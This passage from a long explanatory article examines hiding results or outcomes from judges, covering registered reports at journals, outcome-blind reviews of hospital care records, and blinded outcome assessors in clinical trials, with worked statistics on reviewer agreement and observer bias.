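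Some plans failed because their authors hadn't justified the sample size or hadn't explained why the question would matter if the result were null. Reviewers in the *Comparative Political Studies* pilot had repeatedly raised the second problem.

The editors had hoped that guaranteed publication would encourage authors to try riskier topics and methods, but the first plans seemed to them about as risky as ordinary submissions. They found the format especially suitable for randomised experiments, for which researchers often write detailed plans anyway. The journal hadn't yet tried it on observational studies, which make up about 80% of the papers in top economics journals. The journal was satisfied enough to keep the format, and Journal of Development Economics' *Pre-Results Review (Registered Reports)* (2018) lists it as a permanent track.

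The Journal of Accounting Research tried registered reports for its 2017 conference, also hoping to attract riskier studies. It asked authors to collect at least some new data, which let them credibly claim not to know the results. Reviewers in the political science pilot had sometimes refused to believe that claim.

Bloomfield, Rennekamp and Steenhoven (2018), in *No System Is Perfect*, analysed the papers from that conference, the comments on them and a survey of their authors. They concluded that registration complements the usual editorial process but probably can't replace it. Andrew Gelman quoted this conclusion in a blog post with the same title. Under registration, authors put more effort into planning the study and less into following up the results.

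A drawback of in-principle acceptance is that it gives authors less reason to investigate a puzzling result. When an ordinary study produces one, its authors have a strong reason to run further tests, because reviewers will ask about it. Foster and colleagues had the same worry about economics. Authors remain free to explore their data, which is the usual reply, but that freedom doesn't give them a reason to do so.

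The Journal of Accounting Research has continued to take registered reports, but only occasionally. Its *Request for Registered Reports* (2023) announced that the journal would take proposals every three years and hold a conference between the two stages so that authors could get feedback on their plans. The conference partly solves a problem from the political science pilot, where keeping results secret had deprived authors of comments from colleagues. The journal now also requires authors who generate their own data to preregister their studies (Journal of Accounting Research, 2026). Preregistration means filing a dated plan in advance, usually without any journal reviewing it or promising to publish the results.

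Preregistration takes less work than a registered report, but the evidence for it is weaker. In *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, Pick, Takola and colleagues cite a comparison of preregistered and ordinary studies, excluding registered reports, in which the share of positive results differed by only one percentage point. Many preregistered plans are vague, and researchers often depart from them without saying so. Pick and colleagues also cite an analysis of economics papers in which preregistration reduced selective analysis only when researchers had written a specific analysis plan.

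Wiseman and colleagues describe a more encouraging study, which looked at trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, when researchers were first required to register their plans, 57% of the trials reported a significant effect. Afterwards, 8% did. Other changes over the same period may explain part of the drop.

### Delays, withdrawals and departures from the plan

Researchers who submit a registered report have to wait for the Stage 1 decision before they collect their data. At the *Journal of Development Economics* the average wait was 70 days, slightly less than the 77 days for an ordinary submission in 2018. The five accepted plans took an average of 136 days, including the time spent on revisions, while rejections took 57. The 16 plans still under review may raise the overall average.

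Foster and colleagues advise authors to submit at least three months before they collect their main data, and preferably six months to a year. Large field experiments take years anyway, so they can accommodate the delay, but a student with a one-year project probably can't.

Defenders of the format reply that much of this time isn't extra. Reviewers do most of their work in Stage 1, so Stage 2 should be quicker, and authors with a null result don't have to try one journal after another. Acceptance before the fieldwork can also help young researchers who are looking for a job and won't have results for years. These arguments are reasonable, but a fair comparison would use the total time from first plan to publication. The development economics journal couldn't make that comparison in 2019 because no study had reached Stage 2.

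Withdrawal rates are even harder to find. O'Mahony cites a 2018 survey that found many journals didn't require authors to make their accepted plans public. Without a public list, outsiders can't count how many accepted plans never became papers.

These missing papers matter because authors may withdraw because of their results. Some may lose interest after a null result, which would bring back the bias the format is meant to remove. Others may get an exciting result and take it to a more prestigious journal. The *Journal of Development Economics* allows authors to submit an accepted plan elsewhere, and its editors wondered how many would.

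If 100 accepted plans produced 60 positive results and 40 null ones, and half of the authors with positive results published them as ordinary papers in other journals, 70 registered reports would remain. Of these, 43% would be positive, almost exactly the rate that Scheel and colleagues found. There is no evidence that authors withdraw positive results on this scale, but it would be easy to check if journals listed the plans they had accepted.

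Journals differ in how strictly they treat departures from the plan. Under the template most psychology journals use, even a minor change to the procedure could lead to rejection. Foster and colleagues thought this too rigid for development economics, where a government may change its policy halfway through an experiment or participants may move away between surveys. Their journal expected to allow some flexibility, provided that authors explained every change and showed that the study could still answer its original question. This is sensible for fieldwork, though it makes it easier for authors to present a convenient change as unavoidable.

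The editors also had to hide parts of one accepted plan until the fieldwork was over, because participants who read it might have behaved differently. A public list of accepted plans would need to allow for such cases, perhaps by listing only their titles and dates.

Researchers have found many undisclosed departures from the plan in preregistered studies, but there are few comparable counts for registered reports. Departures should be easier to catch in a registered report. *A guide for social science journal editors on easing into open science* points out that its reviewers assess both the plan and the finished paper, so they can compare the two. Readers of a preregistered study have to find the plan and compare it with the paper themselves.

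O'Mahony checked whether authors had written or changed a hypothesis after seeing the results. She found no sign of this in 12 registered reports and some evidence in 12 ordinary papers. Twelve reports are too few to show that the practice has disappeared, because even if it occurred in one registered report in 20, a sample of 12 would contain no cases about 54% of the time.

She also found that the hypotheses in registered reports were no easier to identify than those in ordinary papers. This is disappointing, since Stage 1 reviewers are supposed to insist on clear predictions, and a vague prediction lets authors claim success for several different results. As a possible explanation, O'Mahony suggests that some hypotheses in ordinary papers are clear only because their authors wrote them after seeing the results.

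### Adoption

The number of journals offering registered reports rose from just over 90 when the development economics pilot began in 2018 to 203 when its editors reported on it in 2019. The Center for Open Science counted 295 in June 2021. O'Mahony reported over 300 in a 2023 thesis, of which 278 offered the format permanently and 36 had used it for a special issue. The figure is still "over 300" in more recent guides, so growth seems to have slowed.

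Many of these journals publish few registered reports. O'Mahony cites a census which found that journals took at least a year on average to publish their first. *Nature Communications* began considering them in 2020 for psychology, neuroscience and epidemiology. In November 2022 it published its first and opened the format to every other field, as it announced in *Expanding registered reports* (2022).

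*Supporting open science practices at multidisciplinary scale* reports that *PLOS One*, a large journal that covers all the sciences, has published 62 registered report articles since it introduced the format in 2020. Over a slightly shorter period, it has published 2,726 study protocols, which are separate articles describing how researchers intend to carry out a study. A protocol gives researchers a publication straight away, which may be part of the attraction. Fear of being cited less is a poor reason to avoid registered reports, because O'Mahony found little difference between their citation rates and those of ordinary papers.

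The use of preregistration also varies greatly between fields. Pick and colleagues report that between 7 and 16% of psychology papers published in 2022 had a preregistered plan of some kind. In ecology and evolutionary biology, the figure for 2023 was below 1%, according to an informal survey. Pick and colleagues found no research on whether registered reports have improved studies in those two fields.

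## Reviewing medical care without knowing what happened to the patient

A journal can judge a study before its results exist, but a hospital can only review care it has already given. It often does so because a patient came to harm, so the reviewing doctors know the outcome when they read the record. To blind them, someone has to remove the outcome from the record.

In an explicit review, doctors check the care against criteria set in advance, such as how quickly a patient with chest pain had a heart tracing. In an implicit review, they rely on their professional judgment. In a structured implicit review, they also rely on their judgment, but they all fill in the same form, which sets out what to judge and on what scale.

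### How a structured implicit review works

Bion, Aldridge and colleagues (2017), in *Two-epoch cross-sectional case record review protocol comparing quality of care*, planned to review 4,000 emergency admissions to 20 English hospital trusts (public bodies that each run one or more hospitals). They wanted to know whether patients admitted at weekends received worse care than those admitted on weekdays.

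The researchers chose the admissions at random from each trust's patient list. They decided against reviewing only deaths, because patients who die are not typical of hospital patients and because the outcome would then have determined which cases the reviewers saw. They needed 200 admissions from each trust but gave it 260 to look for, because records go missing. Staff at the trust masked the patient's name, address, age and postcode, then copied everything from the first seven days, including ambulance records, doctors' and nurses' notes, laboratory results and radiology reports.

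The reviewers were 79 senior doctors in acute medicine. Each attended a half-day of training and then read about 60 records online. The researchers planned to give every reviewer three records from each trust, so that a strict reviewer would lower all the trusts' marks about equally. They also asked reviewers not to discuss cases with one another, because earlier work had found that discussion doesn't make ratings more reliable.

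For each record, reviewers noted any errors, when they happened, what type they were and whether they harmed the patient. If an error caused harm, they rated how preventable the harm was on a six-point scale. Finally, they answered the question "To what extent did this patient receive best practice care?" on a five-point scale from "completely" to "not at all".

*Changes in weekend and weekday care quality of emergency medical admissions* (Bion, Aldridge and colleagues, 2020) reports that reviewers found at least one error in about a quarter of the records, and that care was no worse at weekends. A second doctor independently reviewed 800 of the records, which let the researchers measure how much reviewers agreed.

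On other forms, reviewers rate each stage of care separately. *A new implicit review instrument for measuring quality of care* describes a form for children's emergency care on which reviewers rate how well the doctor gathered information, reached a diagnosis, planned treatment and arranged follow-up, as well as the care overall. A reviewer can then credit a good diagnosis even if the treatment was poor.

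### Taking the outcome out

In the weekend study, Bion and colleagues cut the records at seven days to concentrate on care around the time of admission, which unintentionally hid some outcomes. Half of the patients stayed two days or less, so most records would still have run until the patient went home or died. An outcome-blind review has to cut each record at the decision under review, which comes at a different time for each patient.

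Suppose a patient goes to a trainee doctor with shortness of breath. The trainee assumes it is pneumonia and prescribes antibiotics, without considering a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. To blind a reviewer to what happened next, the hospital would remove everything recorded after the patient left with the prescription, including the later scan, any readmission and any coroner's letter. Some of these later pages may be filed among earlier ones, such as a discharge summary at the front of the folder or a note that the trainee added after hearing the diagnosis. The hospital should also remove any blood test result that came back after the decision, even if the blood was taken before it, because the trainee didn't have that result.

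Some revealing details have to stay in the records. Bion and colleagues didn't tell reviewers which patients had come in at the weekend, but reviewers could have worked it out from the dates. The dates were left in because reviewers needed them to judge whether a specialist had seen the patient in time.

If the hospital also wants to know how well the team responded when the patient got worse, it needs a second version of the case record that ends later, when the team had to decide how to respond. The reviewer who judges the original diagnosis shouldn't see this version before doing so.

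Whoever edits the records needs enough medical knowledge to notice indirect clues to the outcome, such as a prescription for a blood-thinning drug, which may reveal that somebody later found a clot. The editor shouldn't also rate the care. The hospital can set a rule before anyone opens the records, such as "end at the first discharge", to limit how much knowing the outcome affects the editing. Similarly, in the weekend study, university researchers chose the admissions, hospital staff prepared the records and other doctors rated them.

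Blinding is easier when the evidence stops before the outcome. In *Clinician Identification of Birth Asphyxia Using Intrapartum Cardiotocography*, a study from New Zealand, clinicians assessed recordings of babies' heartbeats during labour without being told how the babies fared. The researchers included babies who developed signs of brain injury and babies who did not, so that clinicians couldn't infer a baby's outcome from its inclusion in the study.

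### Experiments that changed the ending

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to judge 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient. The cases covered eight recognised types of complication. For each case, the researchers wrote a second version that changed only the injury, replacing a temporary one with a plausible permanent one or the reverse. They then randomly divided the original and altered cases into two sets and gave them to the anaesthesiologists, who didn't know the purpose of the study.

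The reviewers rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, based on their own idea of reasonable and prudent practice. In 15 of the 21 pairs, their ratings were significantly less favourable when the injury was permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28 points.

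Some of this shift may be reasonable inference. If a patient goes without oxygen during an operation, permanent brain damage suggests a longer period without oxygen than a temporary injury does, and the anaesthesiologist who wrote the chart may have been slow to notice the problem. Reviewers could reason this way because they didn't know that the researchers had invented half of the outcomes. But this reasoning applies only to complications where a worse injury points to worse care, and the inference would have to be very strong to explain a change of about 30 points.

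A larger limitation is that every patient in the experiment was injured, and every reviewer knew it. The experiment shows that the severity of an injury affects how reviewers judge the care, but not how they would have judged it if they hadn't known about any injury.

A British experiment, *Hindsight bias critically impacts on clinicians' assessment of care quality* (Banham-Hall and Stevens, 2019), used a wider range of outcomes. In it, 93 clinicians scored three cases for an imaginary clinical governance meeting, where hospital staff discuss the quality of care. Each patient either recovered fully or died shortly after going home. According to *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, a post on the St Emlyn's emergency medicine blog, the clinicians rated the care of a patient with a swollen leg as good if the patient recovered and poor if the patient died. For a patient with a headache, the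 rating dropped from adequate to poor if the patient died. The outcome made no clear difference to the rating in a case of chest pain, and senior doctors were as susceptible to hindsight bias as junior ones.

Banham-Hall and Stevens call this hindsight bias, although they measured outcome bias. They worry about its effect on families. British hospitals have a legal duty to be open with patients and relatives when care goes wrong, and a biased review could lead a hospital to tell a family that an error killed their relative when it didn't. A biased review could also miss errors that happened to do no harm.

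The pneumonia example above comes from *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 62 Dutch supervisors of trainee general practitioners to give each of six cases a mark out of ten. In every case the trainee failed to consider a second plausible diagnosis. Each supervisor saw three cases in which the trainee's first diagnosis turned out to be right and the patient recovered, and three in which it was wrong and the patient came to harm.

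Trainees scored an average of 6.26 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient was harmed. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so the same reasoning earned a pass on average after a recovery and a fail after harm. Supervisors also made more criticisms after a bad outcome, averaging 2.35 per case compared with 1.80. They didn't change their scores when they marked the trainees again after writing feedback, which suggests that careful reflection may not remove the bias.

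About 97% of the comments concerned the trainee's reasoning rather than the outcome. A head of training who read them would see detailed criticism of a real mistake, but no sign that the supervisor would have been kinder if the patient had recovered. Emerson's journal reviewers similarly found more errors in the paper with a null result.

### Comparing blinded and unblinded reviewers

Experiments that compare only good and bad endings can't show which ending distorts the rating. Supervisors may have been too harsh after the harm or too forgiving after the recovery. Adding a group that sees no ending can help show which.

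Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) included such a group in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*. They randomly assigned 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, to versions of four cases that gave a good outcome, a bad outcome or no outcome. The cases came from an earlier American study, and the care in them ranged from excellent to poor. For three of the cases, the table gives the percentage of doctors who rated the care adequate.

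| Case and intended quality of care | Outcome hidden | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | 84% | 88% | 44% |
| Injury (below average) | 31% | 43% | 9% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 8% | 24% | 5% |

In the fourth case, an excellently managed headache, the outcome made no significant difference.

In the abdominal pain case, nearly all the distortion came from the bad outcome. Most doctors who were told that the patient's appendix had burst condemned care that the case was meant to present as good. In the chest pain case, nearly all the blinded doctors thought the care was inadequate. Learning of a bad outcome hardly changed that, but three times as many doctors approved of the care when they learned of a good outcome. Blinding can therefore protect doctors whose good care ended badly and also reveal poor care that happened to end well. People usually recommend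 it to protect doctors, but a hospital that wants to prevent future injuries may care more about finding poor care.

The doctors also showed hindsight bias. In the abdominal pain case, those who didn't know what happened put the chance of a bad outcome at 15%, while those who knew it had gone badly put it at 32%. Overestimating the risk may partly explain why the doctors who knew the outcome gave lower ratings.

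The cases came from an American study, *The presence of outcome bias in emergency physician retrospective judgments* (2011), which also gave some emergency physicians no outcomes and others a mixture of good and bad ones. Plaum and colleagues describe their results as similar to that study's.

These experiments used short written cases, in which the outcome is hard to miss. That may exaggerate its influence compared with a real record of several hundred pages. But a real review involves a real death and perhaps a lawsuit, which could make the influence stronger. About 870 doctors were invited to Plaum's study, and those who took part may not be typical. Only one participant had served on a medical disciplinary committee.

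Evidence from real records is harder to interpret. *Physician-reviewers' perceptions and judgments about quality of care* (Weingart et al., 2001) analysed official reviews of 1,134 patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. Reviewers questioned the quality of care more often after serious or fatal outcomes. That could be outcome bias, but bad care also causes bad outcomes, so even an unbiased reviewer would find more to criticise among patients who died.

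*Peer review organizations may need to reconsider*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes another study, in which nurses and doctors reviewed the same 1,025 Medicare charts. When doctors disagreed with a nurse who had found a quality problem, one of their usual reasons was that the problem had not led to an adverse outcome. This is a better clue because these doctors were discounting a problem they could see, rather than using a death as a hint about a missing fact.

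The New Zealand study of heart recordings cites a rare direct comparison that used real evidence. In it, 123 health professionals assessed 42 recordings before and after learning what had happened to the babies. Their second assessments were more pessimistic. PSNet, an American patient safety website, similarly notes that radiologists who know a patient's outcome read chest X-rays differently from those who don't.

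Few studies have tested blinded review directly, and most of those used invented cases or a single kind of evidence. As of 2026, nobody seems to have randomly assigned reviewers to read a large set of complete hospital records with or without the outcome and compared their ratings. In the weekend study, hospitals shortened thousands of records and pairs of doctors rated 800 of them, which shows that such a trial is feasible.

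### Why blinded reviewers still disagree

Most reviewers judge care more harshly when they know the patient died. Hiding the death removes this bias, but reviewers can still disagree because they differ in how strict they are, what they notice and what they consider normal practice.

Posner and colleagues (1996), in *Variation in Expert Opinion in Medical Malpractice Review*, had pairs of anaesthesiologists independently assess the care in 103 malpractice claims, after removing other potential sources of bias or holding them constant. The pairs agreed on 62% of the claims, so a lawyer who dislikes one expert's opinion has a good chance of getting a different one from a second expert. Their kappa was 0.37, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This implies that they would have agreed on about 40% of the claims by chance.

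It isn't clear how to choose better reviewers. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, 30 doctors reviewed 319 cases, and their agreement was low (overall kappa 0.28). Neither their years of experience nor their previous work as reviewers predicted how they rated cases. Te (2021) used the weekend study's data in a thesis, *Mortality Case Note Review Use for Hospital Care Quality Improvement*, and found that reviewers' attitudes didn't explain their ratings either.

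Reviewers can also use the scale differently. The two reviewers who tested the form for children's emergency care rated overall care as acceptable for almost the same number of the 178 patients, 136 and 141. But one gave the discharge and follow-up plan the top mark for 10 patients, and the other did so for 64. If a hospital set its standard at the top mark, its results would depend mainly on which reviewer it used.

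Averaging several independent reviews helps. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average:

R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

R is the reliability of a single review, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the records. R_k is the reliability of the average rating from k reviewers. If one review has a reliability of 0.4, the average of six has a reliability of (6 × 0.4) / (1 + 5 × 0.4) = 2.4 / 3 = 0.8, a common target, while the average of two has a reliability of only 0.57.

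In the weekend study, the reliability of a single rating of overall quality was 0.105, much lower than 0.4, so it would take 35 reviewers per record to reach 0.8. At the £10 the study paid for each review, that would cost £350 per patient. Reliability can be low even when reviewers are careful, because there are few real differences to detect when most care is good. Reviewers in this study gave 81% of the records one of the top two marks.

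Bion and colleagues used the same formula to calculate that reviewing 50 records from a trust once each would measure its quality of care with a reliability of 0.854. That figure is probably too high. The formula assumes that every additional review measures the same thing, but these reviews concern 50 different patients. The figure would be right only if care varied between trusts but not between patients at the same trust, and a trust could easily treat one patient well and another badly.

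Adding reviewers doesn't remove a bias they share. If 50 reviewers all know that the patient died, their average rating will be very consistent but still too low. A hospital may therefore need both to hide the outcome and to use several reviewers.

Agreement between reviewers is also a poor measure of whether blinding works. In Plaum's injury case, 9% of doctors thought the care adequate when they knew the outcome was bad, so two of them chosen at random would agree about 84% of the time. With the outcome hidden, 31% thought it adequate, and two would agree only 57% of the time. Knowing the outcome increased agreement because it led nearly everyone to judge the care inadequate. In the abdominal pain case, knowing the outcome reduced agreement from 73% to 51%.

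Disagreement between reviewers can greatly inflate counts of rare events. Suppose better care could have saved 10 of 1,000 patients who died. If reviewers recognise eight of these cases and wrongly include 3% of the other 990, they will report about 38 preventable deaths, nearly four times the true number. Bion and colleagues cite a review of 3,400 deaths in which the share that seemed avoidable fell from 3.6% to less than 1% after adjustment for inconsistency between reviewers.

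Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer raised a similar concern about estimates of how many Americans die from medical errors. KFF Health News reported in *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes* that doctors in Hayward and Hofer's 2001 study examined 111 deaths at seven hospitals for military veterans. The doctors thought that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, but that only 6% were probably or definitely preventable. The estimate therefore changes almost fourfold depending on how sure reviewers have to be that a death was preventable. The reviewers also knew that the patients had died, so hindsight may have raised both figures.

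### The case for showing reviewers the harm

Knowing that a patient was harmed can help a reviewer find a step that everyone missed. If a patient dies of a clot in the lungs, a reviewer who knows this can look for the moment when somebody should have tested for one. A blinded reviewer may read the same notes, think of pneumonia as the trainee did, and approve the care. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* points out that reviewers decide in retrospect whether a diagnosis was wrong, when they have more information about the right one.

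But if several experienced reviewers also overlook the clot, that is good evidence that the trainee's mistake was understandable. The hospital may still want to teach its doctors to recognise such clots. For that it needs the outcome, which it can reveal after the reviewers have rated the decision.

A good form can also prompt reviewers to look for missed steps without revealing what happened. It could have them list the dangerous conditions that might explain the patient's symptoms, then say whether the doctor had ruled out each one. In the pneumonia case, this would lead reviewers to consider a clot whether or not the patient had one.

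*Reduce outcome bias through focused reviewer questions*, from the Credentialing Resource Center, recommends asking reviewers more specific questions. A staff member who has screened the case might ask whether a doctor should have corrected a patient's potassium level immediately instead of four hours later. Such a question saves reviewers time and keeps them focused on the care, but it also suggests that the delay mattered. A hospital using such questions in a blinded review would also need to ask them about patients who did well.

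Harm is still useful for deciding which records to review. Berglund, Pettersson and colleagues (2010), in *How often is a low Apgar score the result of substandard care*, compared 313 babies in Stockholm who were in poor condition five minutes after birth with 313 healthy ones. They used explicit criteria, such as whether staff had let an abnormal heart recording continue for more than 45 minutes. Care was substandard in 62% of the births with a poor outcome and 36% of the others. A hospital that can review only a few births will therefore find more problems if it starts with the babies who did badly. But once reviewers have the heart recording, they can see the delay themselves and need the outcome less.

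Reviewing only the cases that ended in harm also misses most of the substandard care. About 56 in every 10,000 babies born in the county had a low score. If the study's percentages applied to all births, about 35 of those 56 babies would have received substandard care, along with roughly 3,600 of the healthy babies. A hospital that investigated only the low scores would therefore find about 1% of the births with substandard care. This estimate is rough because the study left out some kinds of birth. The worst failings were also more concentrated among the babies who did badly. Even so, Plaum and colleagues have good reason to recommend reviewing cases whatever their outcome.

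Reviews of deaths are the hardest to blind. Bion and colleagues note that the recommended method for national mortality reviews in the UK, structured judgement review, is similar to theirs. Hutchinson (2013) describes the need for methods that help clinical teams distinguish inevitable deaths from those that better care might have prevented. Reviewers can't make that distinction without knowing that the patient died. A hospital could still get a blinded judgment of the care itself by mixing in records from similar patients who survived, ending every record at a comparable point, and having different reviewers judge whether the deaths were preventable.

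## Blinded outcome assessors in clinical trials

In many clinical trials, an assessor records how each patient fared without knowing which treatment the patient received. This is the reverse of a blinded case review, and it guards against observer bias instead of outcome bias.

Research on observer bias provides the strongest measurements of the effect of hiding information from a judge. Trial assessors examine real patients, whereas the doctors in most of the case-review experiments read short invented cases. In some trials, a blinded assessor and an unblinded one rate the same patients. These trials show how far experts' expectations can change what they record, but a hospital can't use them to estimate how much outcome bias to expect, because knowing a patient's treatment is different from knowing that a patient died.

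### Two assessors for the same patients

*Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) analysed trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had used the same rating scale. One trial compared a laser treatment with drugs alone for severe angina (chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart). After a year, a cardiologist who knew which treatment each patient had received interviewed the patients and graded their angina. For the blinded assessment, an assistant interviewed the patients and a cardiologist who didn't know their treatment graded the angina.

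The laser reduced angina by 0.55 standard deviations according to the blinded grades and by 1.17 according to the unblinded grades. Both sets of grades came from the same trial, so differences between trials in patients or surgeons can't explain the gap. Even 0.55 may be too high, because blinding the assessor can't stop patients who know they received the laser from expecting less pain and so reporting less.

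A better-known example is a multiple sclerosis trial of plasma exchange, a treatment that replaces part of the patient's blood. Neurologists who knew which treatment each patient had received found a significant benefit, but blinded neurologists did not. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, warn that this trial may not be typical. The discrepancy appeared for only one of the two treatments tested, and not at every time point. They therefore searched for every trial that had used both blinded and unblinded assessors.

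### The ratio of odds ratios

Many trials record a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound has healed. Suppose 100 patients with leg ulcers receive a new dressing and another 100 receive the standard one. A blinded assessor and an unblinded assessor each decide which ulcers have healed.

| Assessor | New dressing: not healed / healed | Standard dressing: not healed / healed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
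| Blinded | 40 / 60 | 50 / 50 | 0.67 |
| Unblinded | 30 / 70 | 50 / 50 | 0.43 |

The odds of failure are the number of unhealed ulcers divided by the number of healed ones. The odds ratio divides the odds with the new dressing by the odds with the standard one, so a value below 1 favours the new dressing. The ratio of odds ratios then compares the two assessors:

Blinded odds ratio = (40 / 60) / (50 / 50) ≈ 0.67

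Unblinded odds ratio = (30 / 70) / (50 / 50) ≈ 0.43

Ratio of odds ratios = 0.43 / 0.67 ≈ 0.64

A ratio of 1 means both assessors found the same effect, while a ratio below 1 means the unblinded assessor's results favored the new dressing more than the blinded assessor's did.

Researchers describe a ratio of 0.64 as a 36% exaggeration of the odds ratio, which can make the bias sound smaller than it is. In this example, the unblinded assessor judged only ten patients differently, but this doubled the apparent benefit from 10 fewer unhealed ulcers per 100 patients to 20. If the new dressing did nothing and half the ulcers in each group failed to heal, the same bias would make it look as if only 39 in 100 had failed to heal with the new dressing.

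### How much unblinded assessors exaggerate

The 2012 review combined 21 trials with 4,391 patients and found an average ratio of odds ratios of 0.64, the same as in the example. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.43 to 0.96, so the average exaggeration could be anywhere from 4% to 57%. The ratios in individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, and in six of the 21 trials the unblinded assessors were no more optimistic than the blinded ones.

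Unblinded assessors recorded 421 treatment failures in the groups that received the new treatment, while blinded assessors recorded 649. In the control groups, unblinded assessors recorded 563 and blinded assessors recorded 686. Unblinded assessors were therefore more optimistic about both, but they recorded 35% fewer failures with the new treatment and only 18% fewer in the control groups. If they had been equally optimistic about both, the comparison between treatments would have changed much less.

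The bias came from very few patients. In the median trial, reclassifying 2.5 patients, or 3% of those assessed, would have removed the difference between the two assessors' results. In the multiple sclerosis trial, it would have taken two patients out of 140. The assessors disagreed about a median of 22% of patients in the 12 trials with suitable data, so most of their disagreements must have cancelled out.

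A trial can have observer bias even if its assessors usually agree. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found the largest bias on any rating scale in a trial of injections for facial wrinkles. That scale had scored 0.87 for agreement between observers, where 1 is perfect.

For outcomes rated on a scale, the 2013 review pooled 16 trials with 2,854 patients. Unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by an average of 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.40). Blinded assessors found an average benefit of 0.34, so the exaggeration was 68%. That percentage depends on how well the treatments work. The same bias would add 29% to a large effect of 0.8 and 115% to a small effect of 0.2.

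Much of the bias came from a few kinds of trial. In the two trials of laser treatment for angina, the average exaggeration was 0.56 standard deviations. In the nine trials that didn't concern angina, wrinkles or Parkinson's disease, it was 0.06, and the data were consistent with no exaggeration. These groups are small, but they suggest that many unblinded assessors are close to neutral while a few are badly biased.

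*Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2014) applies the same method to trials that measure the time until an event, such as a disease getting worse. Researchers analyse these trials with hazard ratios, which compare how quickly the event occurs in each group. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of research on bias, gives the average ratio of hazard ratios as 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93), an exaggeration of 27%.

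That figure leaves out some eye infection trials that compared a drug taken by mouth with the same drug given through a drip. The pill was the new treatment, but unblinded assessors favoured the drip, perhaps because they expected it to work better. The 2012 review included one of these trials. When the reviewers reversed the direction of bias for that trial, their average ratio fell from 0.64 to 0.57.

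Researchers have since updated this work with a search covering trials up to 2024. They pooled 43 trials with 7,055 patients, combining yes-or-no outcomes and rating scales, and found an average ratio of odds ratios of 0.71 (0.55 to 0.92). The exaggeration is a little smaller than in the 2012 review, but the estimate is more precise and still clearly below 1.

### MetaBLIND compared separate trials

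Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) found a different result in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, part of a project called MetaBLIND. They used meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials of similar treatments, from reviews published by Cochrane, an organisation that collects and assesses medical evidence. They selected meta-analyses that included at least one blinded trial and one unblinded trial, compared the two kinds within each meta-analysis, and averaged the differences.

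In their main test of blinded assessors, Moustgaard and colleagues used 397 trials from 46 meta-analyses. Half of the trials were blinded, and all the outcomes required some judgment. The average ratio of odds ratios was 1.01 (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18), so unblinded trials did not report larger benefits on average. They also found no clear differences from blinding patients or the staff who treated them.

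The outcome's subjectivity made no clear difference either. The ratio was 0.94 for outcomes that left little to judgment, such as heart rate, and 1.10 for highly subjective ones, such as depression scores. If observer bias explained the results, the ratio should have fallen as outcomes became more subjective. But the highly subjective group included only 77 trials, and the interval for its ratio ran from 0.75 to 1.63.

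These results surprised the researchers. They wrote that blinding might matter less than people believe, or that their method might have missed its effect, and they advised trialists to keep using blinding.

### Why the two methods disagree

The intervals around the 2012 estimate of 0.64 and MetaBLIND's 1.01 overlap between 0.86 and 0.96, so a small exaggeration would fit both. But if both methods were measuring the same thing, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 25 tries. The gap probably arises partly from a flaw in one method and partly because the two methods measure different kinds of trial.

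Blinded and unblinded trials differ in many ways besides blinding. In MetaBLIND, trials with blinded assessors were also more likely to have properly concealed the random allocation, which stops doctors from steering particular patients towards a treatment. Moustgaard and colleagues point out that this kind of difference should make blinding look more important than it is, which is the opposite of what they found.

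Other differences between blinded and unblinded trials could hide bias from unblinded assessors. Unblinded trials may enrol a wider range of patients and control treatment less closely, which tends to reduce the benefit. Suppose the true odds ratio is 0.70 in the blinded trials and 0.85 in the unblinded ones. If unblinded assessors exaggerate the benefit, lowering the odds ratio by 18%, the result in the unblinded trials will be 0.85 × 0.82 ≈ 0.70, and the comparison will show no bias. Moustgaard and colleagues adjusted for trial size, missing data and some other features, one at a time, but couldn't adjust for every difference.

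Some trials may also have ended up in the wrong group. *Assessing risk of bias judgments for blinding of outcome assessors* reports that 22% of 8,656 judgments about blinding in Cochrane reviews did not follow Cochrane's handbook. MetaBLIND's researchers used such judgments only for their first search, then checked the trials' publications and dropped 100 of 289 meta-analyses as a result. They still had to guess when a publication didn't mention blinding, and some assessors who were blinded at the start may have worked out the treatment from its side effects.

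Such errors would push the average towards 1, but they would have to be very common to explain the whole gap. If the true ratio were 0.64, about a third of the trials in each group would have to be in the wrong group to raise the average even to 0.86, the lower end of MetaBLIND's interval.

The trials also differed greatly. Most of the 21 trials in the 2012 review tested surgery or another procedure, while only four of the 397 trials in MetaBLIND's test of assessors involved surgery. In the updated review, the ratio was 0.62 for trials of treatments other than drugs, compared with 0.71 overall. MetaBLIND also had to leave out any field where all the trials were blinded, and researchers may always blind assessors in the fields where they most expect bias.

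Few trials use both blinded and unblinded assessors, and those that do may be unusual. An unblinded assessor who knows that a blinded colleague is rating the same patients may take extra care, in which case comparing the two within a trial would understate the bias in trials that use only unblinded assessors.

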